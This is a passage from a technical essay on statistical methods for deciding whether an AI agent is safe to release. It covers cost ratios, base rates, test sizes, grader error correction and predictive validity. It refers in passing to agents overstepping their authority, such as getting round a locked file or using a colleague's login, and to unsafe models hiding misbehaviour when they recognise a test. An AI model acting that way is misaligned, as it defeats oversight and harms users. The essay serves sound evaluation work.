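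A developer can estimate the harm done by a false pass by adapting a formula from Anterola and colleagues. They estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtracting the harm that would have occurred without AI. For a model that oversteps its authority, the developer can multiply the number of tasks by the extra misbehaviour rate and the harm per violation.

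At a million tasks a day, the unsafe model in the running case commits about 900 more violations a day than the safe one. Suppose an average violation costs the user $100 and the developer takes 100 days to notice the problem and withdraw the model. The false pass then costs $9 million. Suppose also that a false fail delays a safe model by two weeks, and that the new model is worth one cent more per task than the old one. The delay then costs $140,000, so the cost ratio is about 64.

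If better monitoring revealed the problem within 10 days, the ratio would fall to 6.4, and the developer should then fail models at two violations on the 3,000-task test instead of one. A few disasters can dominate the average harm. If 1 violation in 10,000 destroys a live system worth $1 million, this adds $100 to the average and doubles the ratio.

The cutoff also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. The factor is lower for restricted access and can be higher for open weights, which anyone can copy and modify. A developer cannot recall open weights after 10 days, so the same model may need a stricter cutoff for an open release. Anterola and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrations, and the size of the exposure factor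 is among the most uncertain.

Besides causing delay, a false fail may lead a developer to retrain an already safe model to ask permission more often. This retraining makes the model slower and more tiresome for users for as long as it is in service.

The ratio of these costs depends on whose costs are counted, because different people bear them. In the lead-poisoning estimates, almost all the cost of a missed case is indirect. The direct medical cost is $63 for a missed case and $1,463 for a detected one, so a clinic that considered only direct medical costs would save money by missing cases. A developer is in a similar position if it bears the cost of every delay while its users bear most of the harm from unauthorised actions.

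The decision-maker's interests can also enter through the values assigned to outcomes, as in the tuberculosis ratio of 400. That ratio comes from a 1971 study that asked a physician about the value of correct diagnoses and the cost of errors. According to Kaivanto and Steel, the values included the physician's fee, self-esteem and reputation, as well as the benefits to the patient and society.

Even a complete total of the harm may not show who suffers it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) mentions that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI developer could likewise give more weight to harm to people who never chose to use the model.

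### Recovering a cost ratio from past decisions

A developer that finds it hard to state a cost ratio can infer one from its past release decisions. Suppose it released models it thought had a 1%, 3% and 5% chance of being unsafe, and held back others at 8% and 15%. Its limit must lie between 5% and 8%, which corresponds to a cost ratio between about 12 and 19. If it claims that a false pass is 50 times as bad as a false fail, it should not have released the models at 3% and 5%.

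In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used this method on AI models that advise patients whether to go to an emergency department. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. The cost ratio that best fitted the two sets of answers varied widely between models and changed with how much a model reasoned.

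Some of the failures that Yamin and colleagues studied came from the trade-off between types of error rather than from poor diagnosis. In an earlier study, ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had caught 48% of emergencies. When Yamin and colleagues told the model reportedly behind the service to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it caught about 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. But the service's decisions were not fully consistent with any single cost ratio. If a developer's past decisions are inconsistent in the same way, the developer cannot infer its cost ratio from them.

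A cutoff implies a cost ratio even when nobody recorded any probabilities. Kaivanto and Steel calculate this ratio for the scientific convention of allowing 5% false alarms. For curves two standard deviations apart, that cutoff has a likelihood ratio of 3.63. At a base rate of 10%, it minimises expected loss only if a false pass is about 2.5 times as bad as a false fail, and at 1% only if it is about 27 times as bad. Kaivanto and Steel stress that these values would justify the cutoff, but that the people who chose it may have had other reasons or may just have followed habit.

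### Trying the cutoff over a range of inputs

Since the developer can't know the base rate or the cost ratio precisely, it should calculate the cutoff for every plausible combination of the two. The table gives these cutoffs for the 3,000-task test. Each entry is the number of violations at which a model should fail.

| Base rate | Cost ratio 5 | Cost ratio 20 | Cost ratio 50 | Cost ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
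| 1% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 1 | Fail every model |
| 30% | 1 | 1 | Fail every model | Fail every model |

At a base rate of 10%, failing any model with at least one violation is the best policy for cost ratios from about 13 to 134, so ratios of 20 and 100 lead to the same cutoff. At a cost ratio of 50, this cutoff is best for base rates from about 3% to 23%. If the developer's estimates extend beyond those limits, it should work on narrowing the estimates or improving the test.

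On a continuous score, any change in the inputs moves the cutoff, but moderate mistakes in the inputs add little to the expected loss. With the two curves and a 10% base rate, a developer that uses a cost ratio of 50 when the true ratio is 20 has an expected loss of 0.46 instead of 0.41. Assuming equal costs when the true ratio is 50 raises the loss much more, from 0.56 to 2.71.

The choice of inputs matters less when the test is better. With the original curves, which are two standard deviations apart, the best cutoff fails 44% of safe models at a cost ratio of 50 and 2% at equal costs. If the curves were four standard deviations apart, those figures would fall to 6% and 0.5%. People who cannot agree on the costs may therefore find it easier to agree to pay for a better test.

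The developer should fix the range of cost ratios before it sees the results. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, specified seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9 in advance and used the same 1/(1 + R) rule for each. Without such a list, a developer whose model had just shown one violation could search for a ratio that let the model pass.

### Is the cutoff a value judgement?

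In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid moral judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is often a moral question. In Rudner's example, people should demand stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

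The decision rule puts the argument into numbers, because the limit of 1/(1 + R) can't be calculated without a value for R. Kaivanto and Steel add that the philosophical debate had largely ignored base rates. Some philosophers have argued that a 5% false-alarm rate is too strict when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel answer that even if a miss is ten times as bad, 5% can still be right when nearly all the suspected dangers are unreal. With the two curves above, this holds when fewer than about 2.7% of them are real. Their calculation assumes that moral values should influence the cutoff, so it can't persuade anyone who rejects that premise.

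Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, only report how probable they are and leave the decision to others. On this view, an evaluator would report that a candidate has a 3% chance of being unsafe, and a company board or regulator would apply its own cost ratio. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) build a similar principle into their training of small AI models. When a problem leaves out the cost of one of the errors, the correct response is to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

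Reporting a probability, as Jeffrey proposed, is good practice because people with different cost ratios can all use the same report. The board or regulator still has to make a value judgement when deciding whether to release the model. The evaluator may also have made value judgements in arriving at the probability. Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research, such as deciding whether to record a tumour as malignant.

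Grading a transcript is a decision of this kind. Suppose a candidate model's only possible violation in 3,000 tasks is an unrequested edit to a code comment, the sort of edit on which Lim and Neo's human and AI graders disagreed. If the grader counts it as a violation, the probability that the model is unsafe is about 7%, and the model fails; otherwise the probability is about 0.7%, and the model passes. An evaluator who reports only one of these probabilities therefore decides for the board whether the model passes.

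The evaluator can leave more of the choice to the board by reporting the likelihood ratio under both readings of the edit. This ratio requires neither a base rate nor a cost ratio, so the board can supply its own. Kaur's template for reporting evaluations includes the likelihood ratio, as well as the cost ratio and prior odds used to set the cutoff, so outsiders could replace those last two inputs with their own.

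Deciding who should set the cost ratio is a political question. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk and bypassed democratic processes. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set such limits, but encourage companies to experiment with them in the meantime. Developers' interest in avoiding delays supports both positions, because a company that sets its own ratio can choose one that lets its models pass.

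Koessler and colleagues would not let a numerical limit alone decide a release, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. The same caution applies to the base rate and harm estimates here. But a developer that departs from the calculated cutoff should say which input it doubts and what value it would use, so that others can check whether the new value changes the decision.

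## Running enough tests and correcting for grader errors

A developer that knows the highest acceptable probability that a released model is unsafe still has to run enough tasks for a good result to bring the risk within that limit. The number of tasks is easy to calculate if each one provides independent evidence and the grader makes no mistakes. In practice, test writers reuse scenarios and graders flag harmless transcripts. Both problems arise even if test conditions match deployment exactly, so we assume for now that they do.

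### What a clean result shows

If a model misbehaves in a share p of tasks, the probability that it gets through n independent tasks without a violation is (1 − p)^n. A model with a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of getting through 520 tasks without one. Kaur uses 520 because AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has that many prompts. A developer that saw no violations in 520 tasks would have learned little, because most models with this violation rate would produce the same result.

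The developer can also ask which misbehaviour rates a clean result rules out. The standard tool is the exact bound that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a model would commit so few violations only 5% of the time. With no violations, the formula is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 clean tasks, the bound is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. The "rule of three" approximates it as 3/n, which gives 0.58%. By either method, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean tasks.

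A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% in each tail, so its upper end is higher, at 0.71% for 520 clean tasks. Evaluators should say whether the interval they report is one-sided or two-sided. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that when every result is zero, two common methods, the ordinary bootstrap and Student's t interval, give an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the test proved the model never misbehaves.

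If the model commits violations, the bound is the violation rate at which it would commit that many or fewer only 5% of the time. A single violation in 3,000 tasks raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, so the bound doesn't tighten steadily as samples accumulate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) found similar abrupt changes when it applied Clopper-Pearson bounds to harmful output.

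A 95% upper bound ignores the base rate of unsafe models, so it does not mean that the model is 95% likely to be safe. After 3,000 clean tasks, the bound is 0.1% whatever the base rate. A candidate in the running case then has a 0.7% chance of being unsafe, but if half of all candidates were unsafe, the chance would be 6.3%, well above the 2% limit for release.

### How many tasks to run and how many violations to allow

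An acceptance plan specifies how many tasks to run and how many violations a model may commit and still pass. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) used such plans to certify how reliably a language model reads long sequences of events. If the model reads 299 long inputs without error, the developer can be 95% confident that it reads at least 99% of such inputs correctly. If one error is allowed, the same claim requires 473 inputs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, uses a 5% failure limit and 90% confidence, which requires 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three.

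The longer plans wrongly fail fewer systems. A system that reads 99.9% of inputs correctly would fail the 299-input plan about 26% of the time, but the 473-input plan about 8%. Both plans give the same protection against passing a system that reads fewer than 99% correctly.

Such plans take their confidence level from convention. In the running case, the cost ratio and base rate set the standard instead, by requiring a passing result to have a likelihood ratio below 0.18. Kaur's formula converts a limit of this kind into the number of clean tasks a model needs:

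n ≥ ln(limit) ÷ ln[(1 − unsafe rate) ÷ (1 − safe rate)]

With rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the model needs 1,905 clean tasks. When both rates are low, n is roughly −ln(limit) divided by the difference between the two rates. If the developer defined "safe" as 1 in 2,000, the difference would shrink and the model would need about 3,400 clean tasks.

A test of 1,905 tasks is the smallest that permits a pass, but at that size it is worthless. After a clean result, the model still has a 1 in 51 chance of being unsafe, and at that probability releasing it and holding it back have equal expected losses. Any other result is a fail. The developer's expected loss is therefore 0.90, the same as if it failed every candidate. With 3,000 tasks and no violations allowed, the expected loss falls to 0.48, because a clean result then puts the chance that the model is unsafe well below 1 in 51.

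A model that commits one violation in 3,000 tasks still fails, even though the result's likelihood ratio of 0.67 is weak evidence that the model is safe. An unsafe model would average three violations in that many tasks, and Kaur points out that a single failure can favour the safer hypothesis when the riskier one predicted more failures.

Tolerating one violation requires 4,463 tasks. The table gives the shortest test at which each number of violations can count as a pass.

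| Violations allowed | Fewest tasks | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that fail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,905 | 14.9% | 17.3% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 4,463 | 6.3% | 7.4% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 7,021 | 2.9% | 3.4% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 9,579 | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.08 |

If a developer allows no violations, its expected loss is lowest, at 0.38, when the test has about 4,460 tasks. Beyond that length, adding tasks increases the expected loss from false fails by more than it reduces the expected loss from false passes.

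These losses don't include the cost of testing. Suppose a false fail costs $140,000, as in the earlier example of a two-week delay. Increasing the number of tasks from 4,463 to 7,021 saves about $29,000 per candidate, or $11 per extra task. Increasing it again to 9,579 saves about $5 per extra task. A developer whose experts spend an hour on each transcript would stop adding tasks much sooner than one with a cheap automatic grader.

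The error rates in the table hold only if the developer chooses the plan before it sees any results. A developer that extends a test after a violation needs to use the rules for sequential testing, because the extension gives the model another chance to pass.

### What existing test suites can show

Kaur audited eight published test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. If a model misbehaves on 1 in 100 prompts, it takes 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no misbehaviour below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. If it misbehaves on 1 in 1,000, it takes 2,995, which is more than any of the suites has. At that rate, the model would show no misbehaviour on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73% of the time.

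Comparing two models takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate, so a suite large enough to show that a model's rate is below 1% can be far too small to support a claim that the model is safer than its predecessor. If a new model halves the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, the audited suites would detect the improvement between 15% and 59% of the time. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 3,700 prompts per model.

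Size is the only feature of each suite that these calculations use. Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied the same ones to every suite, even though the suites measure different things. XSTest, for example, checks whether models refuse harmless requests. The audit therefore shows what a suite of each size could establish about a harm at a given rate, and does not rank the suites.

Kaur also calculates the harm rate below which no feasible benchmark could certify safety. The calculation assumes that a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials and wants a clean result to halve the odds that the model has the higher of two harm rates, one twice the other. The boundary is about 1 in 72,000. It rises to about 1 in 52,000 under the running case's stricter standard and tenfold gap between safe and unsafe rates.

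The lowest failure rate that a developer can feasibly certify falls in proportion to the number of trials it can run. A developer that could run a million trials could certify rates ten times lower. But some harms will be too rare to test for on any budget, and even rare failures can happen often when a model handles many tasks. A model that handles a million tasks a day and misbehaves in 1 of 72,000 would do so about 14 times a day.

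*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) compares methods for estimating how often rare behaviour occurs without waiting for it to happen. One method breaks a rare event into a series of more common stages and multiplies their probabilities. Another tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because it wrongly assumes independence within the model's internal activity. The paper's experiments include a single-layer language model, so they are weak evidence about how the methods would perform on a large agent.

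A developer might try something similar by testing each step of a dangerous action separately. If an agent looks for credentials in 1 in 100 tasks, and misuses those it finds in 1 in 100 of those tasks, it misuses credentials in 1 in 10,000 tasks overall. The second rate has to be measured on tasks in which the agent went looking, because an agent that looks for credentials may be more likely to misuse them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that, if the steps can depend on one another in any way, testing them separately has no advantage over testing the whole sequence.

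### Checking that the test can catch an unsafe model

Kaur prefers to get more evidence by using a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a team of expert attackers can make 90% of unsafe models misbehave, but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. In the running example, one failed attempt would be enough to pass the model.

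Establishing this requires knowing the team's success rate against safe models as well as unsafe ones. If the team also succeeded against 85% of safe models, one failed attempt would have a likelihood ratio of 0.67, and the model would have to withstand five independent attempts to pass. Each attempt has to start afresh, so an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has made only one attempt.

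To measure how often a test catches unsafe models, Kaur recommends running it on a positive control, a model already known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. In the running case, the developer could train a model to overstep its authority in certain situations and then check how often the test catches it. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results. Without those results, nobody can tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the test is weak.

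A positive control helps only if it resembles the unsafe models the developer is worried about. A model trained to overstep may do so more crudely than one that learned to by accident, and an unsafe model that recognises the test may hide the behaviour. In both cases, the control would make the test look better than it is. The success rate against safe models is even harder to measure, because evaluators need a model they already know to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on that rate when no estimate is available.

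Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates and attack success rates are assumed. The formulas also require approximately independent trials. Kaur leaves open whether adaptive attacks could find rare harms in fewer trials than the formulas imply, and calls this the most important unanswered question for the results.

### Similar prompts count for less

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If a model deletes the wrong file in one version of a scenario, it will probably do so in others. The usual correction is the design effect:

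design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. ρ is 0 if results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if prompts from the same template always give the same result. The effective sample size is the total number of prompts divided by the design effect.

Suppose the developer writes 300 scenarios with 10 versions of each, to make 3,000 tasks. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 1,580 tasks, below the 1,905 that a clean result needs, so no model could pass.

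Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide, and in this case it gives the wrong answer. A beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own misbehaviour rate, is more exact. If the correlation is 0.1 for safe and unsafe models alike, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.15, the same as a clean result on about 2,100 independent tasks. The model can still pass, but the expected loss rises from 0.48 to 0.78. With 120 scenarios and 25 versions of each, even a clean result is too weak to justify a pass under either method.

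The developer would therefore gain more from writing new scenarios than from rewording old ones. In practice, results from the same scenario can be highly correlated. For example, Lim and Neo's agents usually got round a locked file but rarely used a colleague's login. The developer would learn almost nothing about other situations from running another 100 sessions with the locked file.

A clean result provides no information about the correlation ρ, because the developer needs at least a few violations to see whether they cluster. The developer therefore has to estimate ρ from models that do misbehave, such as earlier candidates or the positive control.

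Evaluators can partly avoid the problem of related errors by counting larger units. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, each input contained about 43,700 events, and errors within an input could be related. The paper's certificate therefore counts whole inputs, and an input passes only if the model reads every event correctly.

Kaur gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, released in 2023. Evaluators took five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal to four of them. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. The card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, which would be more relevant to users because they receive individual responses. About half the responses to one of the four prompts were affected, so the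 responses were clearly not independent.

### When most flags are false

Graders can miss real violations or flag harmless transcripts. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless transcripts it leaves unflagged. The grader's sensitivity differs from the test's sensitivity, which is the share of unsafe models that fail the test.

Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, and a model oversteps in 0.1% of tasks. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for the share of results that a test of this kind will flag:

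flag rate = (true rate × sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The grader flags 0.59% of tasks, 0.09% correctly and 0.50% incorrectly, so about 85% of its flags are false. Flagged transcripts therefore have the same base-rate problem as failed models, but it is more severe because violations are much rarer than unsafe models.

The table gives the average number of flags in a 3,000-task test.

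| | Correct flags | False flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe model | 2.7 | 15.0 | 17.7 |
| Safe model | 0.3 | 15.0 | 15.3 |

An unsafe model would average ten times as many flags as a safe one with a perfect grader, but it averages only 16% more with this one. If the developer failed every model with at least one flag, it would fail practically every candidate. Raising the cutoff to allow for false flags wouldn't make the test usable, because the likelihood ratio is below 0.18 only for models with four flags or fewer, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 safe models would have so few.

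A much better solution is for people to read every flagged transcript, which means reading 15 to 18 transcripts per candidate instead of 3,000. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the false flags disappear and the only remaining error is that the grader misses 10% of violations. A clean result then needs about 2,120 tasks, compared with 1,905 for a perfect grader, and the expected loss at 3,000 tasks is 0.55 instead of 0.48.

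Reading only a sample of the flagged transcripts, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its sabotage tests, is not enough if one violation can fail the model, because the violation could be in a transcript that nobody read. Reviewers also need a written definition of a violation, or they may disagree with the grader, as Lim and Neo's reviewer did.

Reviewing the transcripts a grader flags doesn't reveal the violations it missed. To measure its miss rate, the developer needs transcripts that people have already labelled as violations. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to such a set to put an upper limit on an AI grader's miss rate. If the grader catches all of 50 known violations, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 5.8%.

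Finding 50 natural violations at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean reading about 50,000 transcripts, so the developer will probably have to collect violations from models that misbehave more often, or write them by hand. Hand-written violations may be more obvious than natural ones, in which case the grader's measured sensitivity would be too high.

### Correcting the flag rate

When reviewers can't read every flag, the developer can try to estimate the true misbehaviour rate from the flag rate. Solving the formula above for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

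estimated rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.5895% − 0.5%) ÷ 0.895, which recovers the true rate of 0.1%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when the denominator is zero. This happens when the grader is as likely to flag a harmless transcript as a real violation, so its flags don't help tell the two apart.

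At low rates, the estimate is very sensitive to the grader's specificity. If the developer assumed a specificity of 99.6% instead of 99.5%, the estimated rate would double to 0.21%. If it assumed 99.4%, the estimate would be negative. The same errors in specificity would hardly matter for a common behaviour. If this grader had produced the 19.2% rate of unauthorised actions that Zhang and colleagues reported, the corrected rate would be 20.9%, and assuming a specificity of 99.4% would lower it only to 20.8%.

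Even if the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly, the number of flags would still vary by chance. For an unsafe model tested on 3,000 tasks, this variation gives the corrected estimate a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.1% rate the developer is trying to measure. If people read all 3,000 transcripts instead, the standard error would be 0.06 points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for deciding when an AI grader is worth using. The formula compares two ways to use a fixed number of human labels. Evaluators can use the labels to measure the grader's errors and then run the grader on unlimited transcripts, or they can estimate the rate from the labels alone. In the running case, the estimate from the labels alone is better, with about one-sixth of the variance of the grader-based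 estimate. The grader would need a specificity of about 99.93% to match that variance.

Lee and colleagues tested seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, one of the weaker graders was accurate enough to do so. Both benchmarks involve outcomes far more common than 1 in 1,000, so they are more favourable to AI graders than a test for rare misbehaviour would be.

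A developer that still wants to correct the flag rate should use nearly all its human labels on harmless transcripts. In this example, uncertainty about specificity counts over 50,000 times as much as uncertainty about sensitivity in Lee and colleagues' variance formula, if both are estimated from the same number of labels. Even with 1,000 labelled harmless transcripts, the specificity estimate would have a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

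Any confidence interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in the grader's sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to do this by repeatedly resampling the data. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviews were similar, and checked its judgments against 164 labelled pairs. Each round drew a new set of papers and new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, then recalculated the corrected rate. Drawing whole papers accounted for the relationship between pairs from the same paper. The measured specificity was 91 out of 94, with an exact 95% interval of about 91% to 99.3%. A correction based on so few labels could not detect a violation rate of 0.1%.

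Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adjust the cutoff to correct for grader errors. They set it below the flag rate expected from a model at the maximum acceptable misbehaviour rate. The margin allows for chance variation in the flags and uncertainty about the grader, so that no more than a chosen share of unsafe models pass.

For a 0.1% failure limit, a 5% share of false passes and 3,000 tasks, a model could pass with up to 10 flags under Feng and colleagues' formula if the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly. Even then, only about a tenth of safe models would pass. If the developer had estimated the specificity from 1,000 harmless transcripts, the cutoff would drop to 4 flags and almost no safe model would pass. They call the performance lost by estimating these rates the "Oracle Gap". Their main example uses a failure limit of 25%, for which the method is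 much more practical.

Other estimators have lower variance. Prediction-powered inference, for example, starts from the human labels and uses the grader's output to refine the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator that performs similarly. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula because it remains valid when violations are more common in the labelled transcripts than in the test. This helps developers who have to collect labelled violations from badly behaved models.

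That advantage depends on the grader making errors at the same rates on both sets. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a grader's error rates can differ greatly depending on which model's answers it judges. He scored graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models could make the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval that seemed to confirm the wrong ranking.

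Fiedler recommends checking this quality score before trusting a correction, because the variance grows rapidly as the score falls. When misbehaviour is rare, this check is necessary but not sufficient. The grader in the running case scores 0.895, which looks excellent, but its corrected estimates are still too imprecise to use.

A grader's error rates can also change with the language of the transcript. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested 20 models that classify content as safe or harmful. On the general part of the benchmark, the models' average score for identifying harmful responses was 5.7 points lower, out of 100, in Southeast Asian languages than in English. A developer that measures its grader's errors only on English transcripts should not use those error rates to correct results from Burmese or Tamil ones.

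### Setting the grader's own cutoff

If an AI grader scores transcripts, the best cutoff for flagging one depends on what happens to the flags.

If the developer counts flags and corrects the total, it should choose the cutoff that gives the most precise estimate of the misbehaviour rate. Patrone and Kearsley (2022), in *Minimizing Uncertainty in Prevalence Estimates*, studied this problem for medical tests. The variance of the corrected estimate is proportional to:

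flag rate × (1 − flag rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-flag rate)²

Suppose a stricter definition of a violation reduces the grader's sensitivity from 90% to 60%, but also reduces its false-flag rate from 0.5% to 0.01%. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, the variance of the corrected estimate falls by almost three-quarters. If the true rate is 20%, the variance increases by more than half. The best cutoff therefore depends on the true rate, which the developer is trying to measure. Patrone and Kearsley suggest starting with a guess, estimating the rate, and then adjusting the cutoff.

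*Classification Under Uncertainty* (2020) shows that the best cutoff for labelling each result correctly also depends on how common positive cases are.

If people will read every flagged transcript, the developer should set a looser cutoff for flagging, because a false flag only adds reading time, while a missed violation never reaches a reviewer. If a looser cutoff reduced the share of violations missed from 10% to 1% but raised the false-flag rate to 5%, reviewers would have about 150 transcripts to read per candidate instead of 15 to 18.

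A cutoff with very high specificity is hard to set reliably from a small sample, because it depends on only the few most extreme harmless scores. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* simulated this for a target of 99.5% and a disease that 5% of people had. In one scenario, setting the cutoff directly from 50 samples gave a typical error of 3.3 percentage points in the corrected rate, and using 200 samples gave 2.1 points. Both errors are more than 20 times the rate that makes a model unsafe in the running case.

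A cutoff on poorly calibrated scores can let through more harm than the developer intended. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied models that give a probability for a yes/no decision, such as whether to block a prompt. They set a limit on the share of allowed items that turned out to be harmful. Simple ways of choosing the cutoff exceeded this limit in about half of the settings they tested, while Learn Then Test exceeded it in 7.8%. Learn Then Test uses separate labelled data to check cutoffs in an order fixed in advance, and stops at the first one that doesn't meet the limit with high confidence.

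This limit would offer little protection in the running case. Between 44% and 67% of the items in Messoudi and Mansar's datasets were positive, so a poorly chosen cutoff let many of them through. But when only 0.1% of transcripts contain a violation, a grader that flags nothing still meets a 5% limit. The developer should instead limit the share of violations that the grader misses, and measure that share on transcripts known to contain violations.

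## Checking whether the test predicts later conduct

A long test with an accurate grader measures how often a model misbehaves on test tasks, but the developer needs to know how often it will misbehave after release. The calculations so far have assumed that these two rates are equal. Predictive validity is how well test results forecast conduct after release. A developer has to measure it directly by comparing earlier models' test results with their conduct after release.

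### Reliability and validity

The question comes from psychology, where employers wanted to know whether a test would pick out good workers. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a textbook on hiring tests, requires statistically comparing people's scores with what they later accomplish at work.

A test is reliable if repeating it on the same model gives similar results. It has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. A test of overstepping might lack construct validity because it partly measures skill, as ScopeBench does when an agent tries to break a limit but can't. Such a test might predict conduct well for today's models but not for more skilled ones.

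Outside evaluators often have to compare models without being able to check whether test scores predict later conduct. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a Norwegian public agency choosing a model to give guidance on public services, with no suitable Norwegian safety benchmark. The paper proposes a series of checks that score differences must pass before they count as evidence that one model is safer than another. It stresses that the agency must still establish construct validity for its own service, because these checks do not prove it.

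### How chance and selection hide a correlation

Evaluators usually express predictive validity as a correlation between test results and later outcomes. Chance variation in either one weakens the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome measure)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between models rather than luck. In the running example, it is 0.28 for the 1,000-task test and 0.54 for the 3,000-task test. The test tasks match the deployed tasks exactly, so the correlation between models' true test and deployment rates is 1. But even if the developer measured deployment rates perfectly, their correlation with the 3,000-task results would be only √0.54, or 0.73. If the developer instead estimated each deployment rate from 3,000 transcripts, the correlation would be 0.54.

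Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula gives the true correlation. A developer should usually correct only for noise in the outcome measure, because it has to make its decision using the noisy test. Correcting for the test's noise as well would make the test look more useful than it is.

Selection also weakens the correlation, because only released models have deployment outcomes. If r is the correlation among all candidates, the correlation among released models is:

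r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here u is the standard deviation of test scores among released models divided by the standard deviation among all candidates. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 among all candidates and the scores follow a bell curve. The correlation among released models falls to 0.51 if the developer releases only the top-scoring half, and to 0.37 if it releases only the top tenth.

The running case is more extreme because the developer releases only models with no violations. Every released model has the same score, so no correlation can be calculated. A weak correlation among released models is therefore poor evidence that a test is useless.

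### What a given validity is worth

A developer can't work out from a correlation alone how many unsafe models will pass. Taylor and Russell (1939) solved this problem for employers with tables that combine the correlation, the share of all applicants who would be satisfactory, and the share hired. For example, suppose half of all applicants would be satisfactory and test scores have a correlation of 0.50 with job performance. If the employer hires only the top-scoring tenth, 84% of those hired will be satisfactory.

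The same method works for model releases. Suppose test scores and deployment conduct both follow bell curves, and the worst 10% of candidates are unsafe. The table gives the share of passing models that are unsafe.

| Validity | Pass the best 90% | Pass the best 50% | Pass the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 8.7% | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.7 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 0.04% |

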